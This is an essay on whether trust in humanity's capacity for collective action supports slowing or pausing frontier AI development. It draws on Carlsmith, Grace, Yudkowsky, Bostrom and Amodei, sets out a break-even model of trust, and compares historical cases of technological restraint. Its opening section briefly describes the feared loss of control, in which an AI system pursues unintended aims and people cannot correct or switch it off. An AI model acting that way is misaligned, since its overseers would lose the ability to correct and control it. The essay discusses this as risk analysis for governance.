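# Trust in humanity's capacity for collective action as a premise in the case for cautious AI governance

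## What the premise claims and what it does in an argument

Trust in humanity's capacity for collective action is the belief that societies, given time and evidence, can deal with a slowly growing danger by reasoning about it together, caring about the people it threatens and cooperating to reduce it. Many arguments for caution about artificial intelligence (AI) depend on this belief. People who want governments and companies to slow, pause or tightly regulate the most capable AI systems usually want time to do research, pass laws, negotiate a treaty or inform the public. If nobody would use that time well, there is much less reason to seek it.

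The caution is mostly about future AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies are trying to build systems that match or beat people at most intellectual work, and some speak openly of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than human experts at nearly all such work. AI safety researchers worry most about loss of control, in which such a system might pursue aims its makers never intended and people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Alignment research tries to prevent this by getting AI systems to pursue the aims people actually have. An existential catastrophe is an event that kills everyone or permanently leaves humanity without power over its own future, and existential risk is the chance of one. AI governance covers the laws, company rules, technical standards and international agreements that might keep that risk low.

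Experts disagree widely about how large the risk is. The question of collective action comes up after someone grants that the danger might be real and asks what a delay would achieve.

### The case for caution, step by step

Set out as an argument, the case runs roughly like this:

1. AI may become catastrophically dangerous.
2. The danger builds over years, with signs along the way.
3. Making AI safe takes time, probably more than an unrestrained race would leave.
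4. Societies that have time and evidence can use them well.
5. So people should buy time, and should build the means to stop AI development in case stopping proves necessary.

The claim that the danger builds over years describes what researchers call a slow takeoff, in which weaker AI systems change the world before the strongest ones arrive. In a fast takeoff, AI would become transformative within days or weeks, and societies could do little beyond what they had already prepared.

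Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, defends the claim about time in a March 2026 essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that if developers lack the time, at each stage, to make sure that the next stage's systems will not destroy humanity, they will fail and humanity will be destroyed. He expects AI systems to take over much of the alignment research and speed it up a great deal, but how long those systems had to work would still matter. He uses the term "capability restraint" for deliberately slowing, limiting or steering AI development so that safety work can keep up. A company with a comfortable lead over its rivals could do this alone, by using the lead to work on safety. A government could do it by licensing, and several governments could do it by treaty.

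The premise is that societies can use time well. Without it, the conclusion does not follow even if everything else in the list is true, because a year in which nobody learns or agrees on anything leaves the danger unchanged.

Published versions of the case seldom state the premise this directly. The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes six points in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024). Superhuman general-purpose AI may be only a few years off, and it carries risks that run up to extinction. Weaker AI can deliver nearly all the benefits people want, and many of the extra benefits of the stronger kind are dangerous in themselves. Good governance can manage the weaker kind, and humanity can refuse to go further by capping the computation that goes into any one system. Only the last two points depend on trust in societies. Sharpe puts that trust up front in *What if we just…didn’t build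 AGI?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), saying the real question is "whether humanity can coordinate to hit the brakes". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, leaves the matter open in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), calling it "deeply unclear" whether social, political and technological systems have the maturity to handle the power AI will bring.

The argument starts from distrust, since nobody would need to slow AI down if the companies and states building it could be relied on to be careful. Oddly, it also depends on trusting much the same people to use the extra time wisely. Aguirre's essay contains both attitudes. He argues that no institution today could hold a superhuman AI without inviting attack from rivals, and that competition would push everyone into handing control to the machines. Yet he also calls coordination a strong human capability and writes that "we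 are actually excellent at it when we choose to be".

The idea of a collective action problem reconciles the two attitudes. In such a problem, all would gain if all acted, but each is tempted to leave the effort to others. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's later essay *Keep The Future Human*, gives climate change and antibiotic resistance as examples of a closely related trap, in which nearly everyone is worse off than they could be because moving first would put anyone at a disadvantage. People in these situations may act recklessly on their own but sensibly once a rule binds them all. Carlsmith relies on the same idea when he defends domestic regulation of AI on the grounds that states exist partly to solve coordination problems that private actors will not. It is therefore coherent to distrust what people do separately while trusting what they can do jointly, but the argument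 then depends on the claim that joint action will happen in time.

### Four abilities inside one premise

"Using time well" covers several abilities that can fail separately.

A society first has to notice the danger, which means someone must detect that AI systems are gaining a harmful skill or behaving in ways their makers did not intend, and the news must reach people with the power to act on it. Then officials, experts and the public have to reason about uncertain evidence well enough to get near the truth without panic or denial. Those who decide have to care enough about harm to strangers, other countries or people not yet born to give it real weight. Finally, parties who distrust each other, and who could each gain by holding out, have to cooperate by settling on a course and keeping to it.

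A failure in any one of these abilities can waste the time. A government may understand the risk and still race because its rival is racing. Two governments may be willing to cooperate but choose the wrong measure because the public debate went badly. Caring perhaps has the best substitute, self-interest, since decision-makers have a selfish reason to avoid a catastrophe that would kill them too. But self-interest is a weaker substitute when the harm would arrive after they leave office, or when they think their own project is the safe one.

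*Paths and waystations in AI safety*, an earlier essay by Carlsmith in the same series, shows where these abilities fit in the wider problem. In his account, each developer has a capability frontier (the most powerful AI it has built) and a safety range (the most powerful AI it could build safely), and the task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range, risk evaluation tracks where the frontier and the range lie, and capability restraint holds the frontier back when it would otherwise leave the range. He compares this to exploring a dark cave whose walls carry a toxic slime. The explorers need a heat lamp to melt the slime, a flashlight to see where it is, and the self-control to stand still until the way is clear.

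Carlsmith places what he calls backdrop capacity, the general health of a civilisation, behind all this. It includes the quality of public discourse and forecasting, the ability to coordinate and to settle conflicts productively, and virtues such as wisdom, prudence and compassion. This list closely matches the four abilities, all of which can change. Carlsmith thinks advanced AI could improve or degrade them, and Aguirre says AI has so far degraded the systems by which people reach a shared understanding, by flooding them with generated content and steering people towards what divides them most. A good record on earlier dangers is therefore evidence about societies whose public debate was not yet affected by AI.

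### Can, can if helped, will

People hold the premise at different strengths, and it is easy to slide from one to another in the middle of an argument.

In its weakest version, the premise is that societies *can* respond well, meaning that they do so in some realistic course of events. A single past success against a comparable danger would be strong evidence for it. If this version is true, planners should not treat restraint as impossible, and the means of restraint are worth having ready, but it does not justify relying entirely on restraint happening.

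A more demanding version of the premise is that societies can respond well, but only with help they would otherwise lack, such as clear evidence, trusted institutions, or a way for rivals to check on one another. This version justifies spending money and effort on that help, and it justifies delay to the extent that the help is on its way. Aguirre's later chapter fits this version. He writes that the less powerful AI he favours is manageable "if there is will and coordination to do so", and that decent institutions equipped with AI tools could manage it. He adds that they could also fail, and admits that society's failure so far to control addictive and manipulative online services "does not bode well".

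The most confident version of the premise is that societies *will* respond by default, with no special effort from anyone. The closest argument to this is the case for relying on ordinary adaptation. On jobs, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that firms have to build products, reorganise their work and deal with regulation, which slows the economic disruption from a new AI capability. The essay's confidence in default responses varies with the danger, however. Attackers can misuse a tool without waiting for organisations to adopt it, so the outcome depends on whether the capability helps attackers more than defenders and on how much resilience people build.

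The most confident version of the premise gives the least support to special caution. If societies will respond unprompted once the evidence arrives, nobody needs to campaign for a pause or build the means to stop AI. Someone who thinks societies cannot respond at all has no reason to accept delay either. That person can only put everything into technical safety work at full speed, or hope that one country or company gets far enough ahead to impose restraint on the rest. The case for caution needs a view between these two, in which societies can use extra time well but may not.

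It also matters which societies are trusted. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about governments regulating companies within their own borders, but considerably more pessimistic about restraint between geopolitical rivals, who have no authority above them. A reader who accepts the premise for one country's parliament but rejects it for the relationship between the United States and China would have good reason to support national licensing but only weak reason to expect a treaty.

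### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith's 2026 essay argues for restraint while claiming fairly little about how likely restraint is. He starts with people who concede that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing AI down, but who still oppose any slowing. He says their position for those scenarios amounts to "our plan is to die". He wants a better plan, so he puts special weight on "building the brakes", which means gaining the option to restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it.

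Carlsmith first asks what an idealised civilisation would do if it could start and stop a fully effective slowdown at will and without side effects. His best guess is that it would delay superintelligence for several years while learning how to make it safe. He then considers the actual world, where the usual objection is that serious international restraint will never happen. Katja Grace had earlier protested, in AI Impacts’ *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, that people dismissed the idea before thinking about it, and Carlsmith also finds the dismissals hasty. He thinks they rely too heavily on the present political climate, since political will could change a great deal as AI affects more lives and evidence of its dangers accumulates.

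He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of a ban on superintelligence, to show that people can make very large efforts. In the Second World War, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million personnel and spent about $6 trillion in today's dollars. This is good evidence of how much effort frightened societies can make, but it is weaker evidence for the premise as a whole, because the Allies faced an enemy who was already attacking them, whereas AI restraint would require rivals to cooperate against a harm that none of them has yet suffered.

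Governments also have a practical reason for hope because they can monitor and control the chips used for frontier AI, which needs enormous amounts of computing power and depends on a supply chain with very few firms at its narrowest points. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could use this to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years and possibly quite a bit longer, that nobody was building world-ending AI.

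He doubts that it would hold for decades, mainly because of progress in algorithms. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. The rate might well fall during a pause, because fewer people would be working with fewer chips, or rise if AI systems did the research. Governments would find algorithmic research much harder to monitor than data centres, and the surveillance needed to be sure of catching it would itself be frightening.

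A restraint regime also has to do more than stop development. Carlsmith wants it to allow safety research and harmless uses, and to approve the next stage of development once that stage is safe enough. He imagines a series of decisions, each with its own standards, and warns against thinking in terms of a single pause after which the race resumes. The argument therefore needs a stronger premise, because a society that reasons and cooperates well at one stage must do so again at the next, when the alarm has faded and commercial pressure has probably grown.

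Carlsmith concludes that limited or temporary restraint could make a meaningful difference, and that full success "remains, at least, a live possibility". In the terms used above, he claims that humanity *can* exercise restraint, to a large extent *if helped*. He thinks AI tools might widen the options for restraint, but notes that restraint is an especially political problem and so harder to solve by adding AI labour. His conclusion supports serious work on restraint, but not dropping technical safety research to promote a ban, which he explicitly rejects.

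### How much trust the argument needs

Delaying a technology means giving up a lot. Whether "a live possibility" is enough to justify delay depends on how much is lost by waiting, what the delay gains if it goes well, and what happens if it goes badly. Carlsmith gives figures for the first of these.

Even a perfectly run delay would leave people exposed for longer to dangers that safe superintelligence might protect them from. For civilisation as a whole, Carlsmith assumes a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI over a century, or about 0.1 percentage points a year. For living individuals, he uses a figure of about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, or 0.75 percentage points. He then assumes that safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, an assumption that favours speed. On this simple model, delay is worthwhile when each year of it lowers the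 risk from AI by more than the risk that superintelligence would have removed in that year. Carlsmith thinks this is quite easy to achieve for at least a few years, though maybe not for decades.

Those calculations assume that people use the time. To see how much trust the case needs, let *p* be the probability that societies use a given year well. Suppose a year used well cuts the risk from AI by 2 percentage points and a wasted year leaves it unchanged. (The 2 is invented for illustration, as are all the figures below for a year's benefit or harm.) The expected gain is 2*p* points. Setting this equal to the loss from waiting a year gives the break-even level of trust, which is 0.1/2, or 5%, for civilisation and 0.75/2, or 37.5%, for living individuals.

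Now let a badly used year do harm. If the attempt at restraint backfires and raises the risk by 1 point, the expected gain falls to 2*p* − (1 − *p*), and break-even trust climbs to about 37% for civilisation and 58% for individuals. With *c* for the yearly cost, *b* for the benefit of a year used well and *h* for the harm of a year used badly, the general rule is

$$p^{*} = \frac{c + h}{b + h}$$

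The table keeps the benefit at 2 points and varies the harm.

| Rise in risk if the year goes badly | Break-even trust, civilisation (cost 0.1) | Break-even trust, living individuals (cost 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 37.5% |
| 0.5 points | 24% | 50% |
| 1 point | 37% | 58% |
| 2 points | 52.5% | 69% |

On the civilisational reckoning, the threshold depends almost entirely on backfire. With a 1-point harm from backfire, removing all losses from delay lowers the threshold only from 37% to 33%. The threshold also barely changes if Carlsmith's 10% a century is replaced with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6%, which Carlsmith rounded up. Someone who gives great weight to future generations can therefore more or less ignore the losses from waiting in the early years and focus on how likely the attempt is to make matters worse, and by how much.

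For someone who counts only people alive now, deaths during the delay matter too. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses an individual death risk of 2.5% a year. Carlsmith thinks that is too high, but with that figure a year of waiting would lose more than the 2 points it could gain, and no amount of trust would justify it. Similarly, according to an earlier forum post, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, accepting a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more.

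Later years of delay will probably also reduce risk by less than 2 points, because early safety research can solve the easier problems first. If a later year used well removed only 0.2 points, break-even trust on the civilisational reckoning would be 50% even with no risk of backfire. A delay also cannot remove more risk than there is, which is why Carlsmith criticises advocates who call for restraint even at a total risk of 1% or less, without asking how fast safety work is reducing it.

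The thresholds look more demanding when we consider the four abilities separately. If a good year required all four and they failed independently, each would have to work about 47% of the time for a 5% chance of a good year, and about 78% of the time for a 37% chance. Assuming independence is surely too harsh, since a country that argues well about risk is probably also better at noticing it. Still, modest doubts about several abilities amount to a large doubt that they will all work in the same year.

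Carlsmith worries most that restraint could backfire by concentrating power. A strict international regime may push AI development into a single project, or depend on one country dominant enough to enforce it, and whoever controls the result could abuse it. He also fears that democracies would give up a lead to authoritarian states, that a clumsy effort would provoke a backlash without improving safety, and that unused progress would pile up during a pause and then reach an unprepared world all at once. Some of these dangers are contested. A critic commenting on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a forum essay against pausing, rejects the idea that the alternative to an infeasible pause is a sudden world dictatorship, arguing that states mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating one.

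The harm from a failed attempt also depends on what the attempt involves. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency and setting dates on which powers expire. If measures like these halved the harm in the example from 1 point to 0.5, the trust needed on the civilisational reckoning would fall from 37% to 24%. Creating a power to halt AI research without yet using it reduces the harm further, because the yearly losses from delay start only when someone uses it, although a government could misuse such a standing power.

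## How AI safety researchers have judged collective action

Researchers who fear AI have often doubted that the rest of humanity would help contain it. Through the 2000s and 2010s, many of them thought a joint decision to hold AI back was close to impossible, so they worked on making AI safe themselves. That began to change around 2022, and some of the most pessimistic now campaign for a worldwide ban.

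### Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early appeal for restraint in an essay for Wired (2000). He worried that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) might yield products that copy themselves. Companies were developing all three for profit, and the work didn't require uranium or a government laboratory. He thought any shield against such products would be at least as dangerous as the products, and that fleeing into space would leave most people behind. So he called for relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

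Joy knew that scientists and states had done badly at collective action before. After 1945, American politics and distrust between the United States and the Soviet Union prevented every plan to put nuclear weapons work under international control. He took hope from the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons, which rogue states and terrorists could easily have copied. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. This precedent is weaker than he made it sound, since the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly ran a very large weapons programme anyway.

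He expected verification to be hard wherever forbidden work looks like legitimate work, and he wanted scientists to take an ethical oath and blow the whistle on violators. He based his optimism on people's "great capacity for caring", though he wished humanity had gained more collective wisdom over the past few thousand years.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed that the dangers were real, and had helped bring them to Joy's attention. But he thought it untenable to give up a whole field. He argued that a general trend towards smaller devices was leading to nanotechnology, and that many separate projects were pursuing it for different reasons. No company or country could realistically drop out, and a ban would drive the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would pursue it. Kurzweil accepted only "fine-grained" relinquishment,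 such as a rule against building devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation that wanted to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, gave a harsher reply. Its *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero, because six billion people would never agree to forgo such large medical, economic and military benefits. It argued that partial relinquishment would be worse than none, since it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to hateful or authoritarian ones. The institute therefore wanted open societies to develop these technologies faster. It also thought relinquishment wrong in itself, because billions of people would die of diseases that the technologies might cure.

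People still object to slowing AI because they think others would carry on in secret and only the careful would stop. Whether work can continue in secret depends heavily on the technology. Small, cheap projects can be hidden, as Kurzweil expected of nanotechnology, but a company would struggle to hide the data centres that frontier AI now needs. Joy's critics had a stronger argument about open defiance, since a state that refuses to join a ban has no need to hide its work.

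### What the completion conjecture implies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on the ways humanity might come to ruin, judged it "probably impossible" to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He was assuming a world of many independent powers with limited surveillance, and technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. He also thought that an imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for some technologies, such as chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for nanobots that replicate in the wild, because a single breach could destroy humanity.

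Bostrom doubted that bans would hold, so he proposed changing the order in which inventions arrive. This approach, which he called differential technological development, means holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them. He thought superintelligence was worth having early because it could help with other risks and people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. He also wanted states to be ready to use force against countries that refused to help regulate a technology that could destroy everyone.

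In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) stated what he called the technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. On this view, people eventually obtain even a neglected capability, either by a roundabout route or because general progress has made it so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom wrote that the conjecture could be false if some capability stayed too difficult forever, or if people never developed a technology that they could have developed. He added that obtaining a capability does not mean using it.

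The conjecture includes no dates, so it is compatible with a delay of ten years or two hundred, and Bostrom allowed that funding decisions could bring some capabilities sooner than others. Someone who accepts it completely can still want to slow AI down while safety research catches up, and has reason to doubt only a permanent ban. The claim that "someone will build it soon anyway" needs its own evidence about rivals, money and hardware, though in practice people easily infer it from "someone will build it eventually". Under the conditions in Bostrom's 2002 paper, frontier AI is now a borderline case, because it has enormous commercial potential but a narrow chip supply.

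### A small group that gets there first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), worked out a strategy for people who expected no help from the rest of the world. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues explained in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the institute wanted to prevent a catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems clever enough to improve themselves become far more capable than people.

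In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. One group can carry out a local strategy, a majoritarian strategy needs most people to cooperate, and a unanimous strategy fails if anyone defects. He thought slowing a dangerous technology was majoritarian and therefore difficult, while halting one usually required unanimity and was therefore impossible.

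When he applied this to AI, he guessed that some system would probably make a sharp jump in intelligence, and that the character of that one system could then settle the outcome for everyone on Earth. If so, a treaty that nearly everyone kept might achieve nothing. An agreement to build only limited AI would not help either, because people would go on producing AI systems until one happened to be a superintelligence.

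He also drew some hope from this guess. If the first superintelligence determines humanity's future, a single competent group could protect everyone by making that one safe, without asking permission. The group would have to get the design right on its first try, before anyone else built AI to a lower standard.

Yudkowsky granted that some political movements win after decades of work, though he warned that history books focus on the few that had an impact. His main point was that raising a hundred million dollars is vastly easier than pushing through a global political change. This comparison is unfair to politics, because the money pays for a team whose task Yudkowsky himself described as extremely difficult. He should have compared the difficulty of global politics with that of solving the technical problem.

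Five years later, Yudkowsky's view of the outside world had not changed. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a meeting between MIRI and several sceptics of its plans, including Dario Amodei. Yudkowsky began his account of the institute's work by saying that "civilization doesn't seem to be handling AI".

The idea that careful people should build powerful AI first persisted after MIRI's version of it ended, and several people who feared AI founded or joined the companies building it. Anthropic defends its own existence by arguing that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has remarked that this reasoning can sound odd. Developers tell him they must hurry because they cannot trust their human rivals, yet they also say they will be able to trust the superintelligent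 AI they are building. A developer could reply that it can shape the aims of its AI but not those of its competitors, though the strength of this reply depends on how well alignment research works.

### Yudkowsky's despair in 2022

By 2022 Yudkowsky expected both alignment research and a joint refusal to build AI to fail. Katja Grace's essay for AI Impacts quotes two of his posts from that year. In *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both understood the danger and backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. In *AGI Ruin* he guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others could too, because the chips that train AI were everywhere and researchers kept improving and publishing their algorithms. Even if every powerful actor held back, he argued, they would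 only postpone the deadline for solving alignment, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

He also saw little value in delay because researchers would have to align a dangerously powerful system on the first critical try. He thought this alone would gravely threaten humanity, even if they had unlimited time. On this view, a well-used year of delay brings very little benefit, so under the break-even formula given earlier, justifying it takes a correspondingly high level of trust.

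### Grace's diagnosis

Grace wrote her December 2022 AI Impacts essay for people who had dismissed slowing AI down. It opens with a caricature of their conversations. In it, they spend fifteen years proposing to design a godlike, perfectly good AI. When somebody says this sounds ambitious, they reply that it is important and that they are extremely smart. After they eventually give up, somebody suggests trying to stop the dangerous AI, and they answer that coordinating so many people would be delusional.

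She objected that people tried harder when the technical work was difficult but stopped when the social work was. She called this a "can't do attitude" and compared it to that of a friend who is invited to the beach and mentions a package that is due, then the wind, then a jacket that needs washing. She wrote that if people had treated technical safety the same way, Yudkowsky would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

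A partial defence of the unequal standard is that a small team can work on a technical problem without anyone's consent, while restraint needs the consent of people who stand to lose by it. This makes collective action harder to control, but it does not show that technical work is more likely to succeed.

Grace also described something close to a taboo on discussing a slowdown of AI. Many people associated the idea with sabotage or terrorism and dropped the subject. Others disliked sounding like Luddites, found building minds too fascinating to oppose, or hoped that superintelligence would come in time to save their own lives. She suspected that people tended to treat every force as either zero or unlimited, and so counted a temporary delay as no delay.

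Many safety researchers also had friends at the AI companies and felt that calling for a slowdown would betray them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that regulation would fail because everyone likes research that creates jobs and cures diseases, and that attempting it would make AI researchers see safety people as enemies. Grace replied that AI researchers do not want to destroy the world either. In one survey, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10%. If friendship really did prevent the safety community from arguing for a slowdown, she added, plenty of people outside it could.

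She also thought that even a year or two of delay was worth having. Each extra year gives eight billion people more time, and only a tiny part of that time has to be spent on something useful. Geopolitics changes, public opinion can turn quickly, and one year of delay may win support for the next. She suspected that delays could be longer, since regulation and public distaste often hold things up for much more than a year or two.

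One of her weaker arguments was that if AI is as dangerous as she fears, good information might lead people to avoid building it without a treaty, much as people everywhere avoid eating sand because they know it is bad for them. She supported this with simple games in which racing is irrational for anyone likely to die by winning. But most people building AI do not expect it to kill them, and the dispute is over whether they can be persuaded that it might. Her evidence that persuasion is easy came largely from chats with drivers, a makeup artist and her therapist, and she admitted that she was not confident in it.

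### Testing the list of restrained technologies

Her historical evidence is better. Grace listed technologies that she guessed had substantial economic value, but that people researched or adopted far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. The American drug regulator, for instance, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also argued that even when nobody is resisting a technology, the economic pressure behind it is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

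AI offers very large profits and states compete over it, so the useful question about each case is whether it had either feature. The table shows rough judgements for the main examples on the AI Impacts list.

| Technology | Large profit at the time? | Rivalry between states? | How far restraint reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Yes | Some | Slow in many Western countries; France and China built many reactors |
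| Fracking | Yes | Some | Bans in several European countries; a boom in the United States |
| Genetically modified crops | Yes | Mostly over trade | Tight limits in Europe; widespread planting in the Americas |
| Early recombinant DNA research | Not yet | Little | A short voluntary moratorium, then safety guidelines |
| Strep A vaccine trials | Modest | No | About three decades in the United States |
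| Human cloning and heritable gene editing | Small | Possible later | Nearly worldwide |
| Geoengineering | Small | Possible later | Little beyond small experiments |
| Biological weapons | No | Yes | A worldwide treaty, with a large secret violation |

Where profits were large, some countries held back while others took the business. Restraint came closest to being worldwide where a technology offered little money or military power at the time, as with cloning and geoengineering. Biological weapons did involve real rivalry, but Grace wondered whether the weapons on her list were just not very useful.

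Human genetic modification is probably the hardest case for pessimists about collective action to explain. Grace noted that countries have barely pursued it, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to abstain. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who had edited babies' genes. But a government that began such a programme would wait a generation for any national advantage, whereas a new AI model can earn money within weeks.

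No case on the list combines large immediate profits, strong rivalry and worldwide restraint. The list refutes the claim Grace was arguing against, that nobody can slow a valuable technology, but it doesn't show whether rivals can jointly give up something each of them badly wants.

However, restraint by only some countries might achieve more with AI than it did with fracking. When France banned fracking, American drillers carried on. Nearly all the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so rules in those two countries would cover most frontier AI development for a while.

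The vaccine case also illustrates the risk of too much restraint. A regulator that blocks trials of a vaccine against such a deadly disease for thirty years may be making a terrible mistake, and Grace conceded that much of the caution she described was "probably-excessive".

### From despair to campaigning

The argument became public within months, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre helped to found, published an open letter in March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The laboratories carried on. Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the signatories were asking for too little. He wrote in *Time* that large training runs should stop everywhere and indefinitely.

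In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, which its leaders now thought extremely unlikely to succeed in time. They had long considered an international halt a very poor option. It now looked better to them because they had lost so much confidence in the technical plan, not because they had come to trust governments.

Yudkowsky's new position is more consistent with his old one than it may seem. In 2022 he claimed that refusing only delays the end unless progress in hardware and software stops completely. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue for attempting such a stop. They want governments to put the most powerful chips under international monitoring and to outlaw research into more efficient AI methods. They cite the Allied mobilisation in the Second World War, an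 example Carlsmith borrows, to argue that humanity could manage it.

Humanity's ability to mobilise is doubtful evidence that it can also refrain. In a war effort, contributions add up, so an ally that sends half the troops it promised still helps. But a ban on superintelligence could fail because of one secret project, even if everyone else complied.

The wartime mobilisation that shows how much frightened societies can do also provides an example of people failing to stop developing a weapon. In his Wired essay, Joy writes that some physicists on the American atomic bomb project thought the work should perhaps stop after Germany surrendered. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project's scientists, argued for continuing, and they did. Joy thinks the most likely reason was momentum, since the first test was close.

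In a note to her AI Impacts essay, Grace also describes a smaller success, in which the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues kept nuclear findings from helping Germany. Some sent their papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but asked the editors to delay printing them indefinitely. These ambitious scientists showed real restraint, and the arrangement was a clever way to protect their credit. But they were keeping a secret from an enemy rather than making an agreement with one. The appeal to the war therefore helps answer the objection that a ban would be too big or too expensive, but does little to answer the objection that the other side would cheat.

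### Amodei's two essays

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that he believed deeply in "humanity's spirit and its nobility", and that humanity's odds were good if people acted decisively and carefully. He called belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling. But he also described the arrival of powerful AI as inevitable, and thought nobody could sustain a halt or even a substantial slowdown, because other companies and authoritarian states would keep going. He favoured voluntary steps by companies and limited regulation. He thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be justified, but only on stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger.

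Amodei partly blamed campaigners for the fact that by 2025 politicians were thinking mostly about AI's opportunities, even though he thought the danger was closer than before. In his account, some of the least sensible voices became prominent in 2023 and 2024, and they provoked a backlash by using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. If he is right, an early appeal for collective action can make later action harder. But he gave little evidence that milder campaigning would have prevented the shift, and the money at stake and competition with China could explain much of it.

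By September 2026 Amodei was asking for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on how fast it moves, and that countries cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in evaluators, and that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed about pacing and promised to match that commitment. Pacing is less than the halt Amodei had ruled out in January, but it needs the trust between rivals that he had doubted then. Bringing in evaluators does not by itself slow anyone down. Rival executives evidently can want a slower pace at the same time, which many pessimists would not have predicted, but they still have to agree on one and keep to it.

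### Habit or sound inference?

Grace attributes much of the old pessimism to social habit. Her evidence is mostly her own experience, and she acknowledges that she has only one person's view of a large community. She reports in the AI Impacts essay that people tended to move towards her view when she argued with them, which suggests they had not already thought the matter through. Their reasons also varied widely. Some thought slowing AI was futile, while others thought it would work and do harm.

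The pessimists may instead have reasoned soundly from what they knew. Their conclusion follows if AI needs little hardware, if it may advance suddenly, and if one defector can cause a disaster for everyone. These were reasonable beliefs in 2008, when AI researchers worked on ordinary computers, nobody knew which line of research would become dangerous, and an inspector would not have known what to inspect.

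Since then, the first two assumptions have become harder to defend. Frontier AI now needs huge data centres, and Amodei describes the growth in its abilities over the past decade as smooth. The hardware had already changed a great deal by 2020, but most people in the field reconsidered restraint only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew the attention of the public and politicians. So researchers in the 2000s were probably pessimistic largely because they reasoned from their assumptions, but habit explains much of why the pessimism lasted into the early 2020s. Algorithmic progress still gave pessimists a serious argument even then, and it is Carlsmith's main reason for doubting that restraint could last for decades.

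Some dissenters think the case for slowing down relies more on rhetoric than on analysis. The Extropy Institute compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because believers give up little and disbelievers risk eternal damnation. A large enough catastrophe can make any precaution look rational, and on this view Joy skewed the argument by assuming that relinquishment would work and would require little sacrifice. Amodei similarly criticizes people who say that no action is too extreme when the fate of humanity is at stake. He also thinks that those who consider an AI takeover inevitable have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for proof.

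The complaint is a fair criticism of Joy, who never estimated how likely relinquishment was to succeed, and of anyone who cites the Second World War without saying how a ban would deal with cheats. It is a less fair criticism of Grace, who wrote that she was unsure whether any particular attempt to slow AI in the near term was a good idea, though she tentatively guessed that it was. She asked people to work out the costs and the chances of success before ruling out the whole approach.

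## Noticing a danger that grows slowly

Societies have dealt with slow dangers at very different speeds. In 1974 chemists warned that a family of industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light, and 13 years later governments agreed to cut those gases. Scientists warned about lead in petrol in 1922, yet rich countries began to phase it out only in the 1970s, and the last country stopped selling leaded petrol in 2021. Extra time for AI safety is worth much more if societies can manage something like the ozone response.

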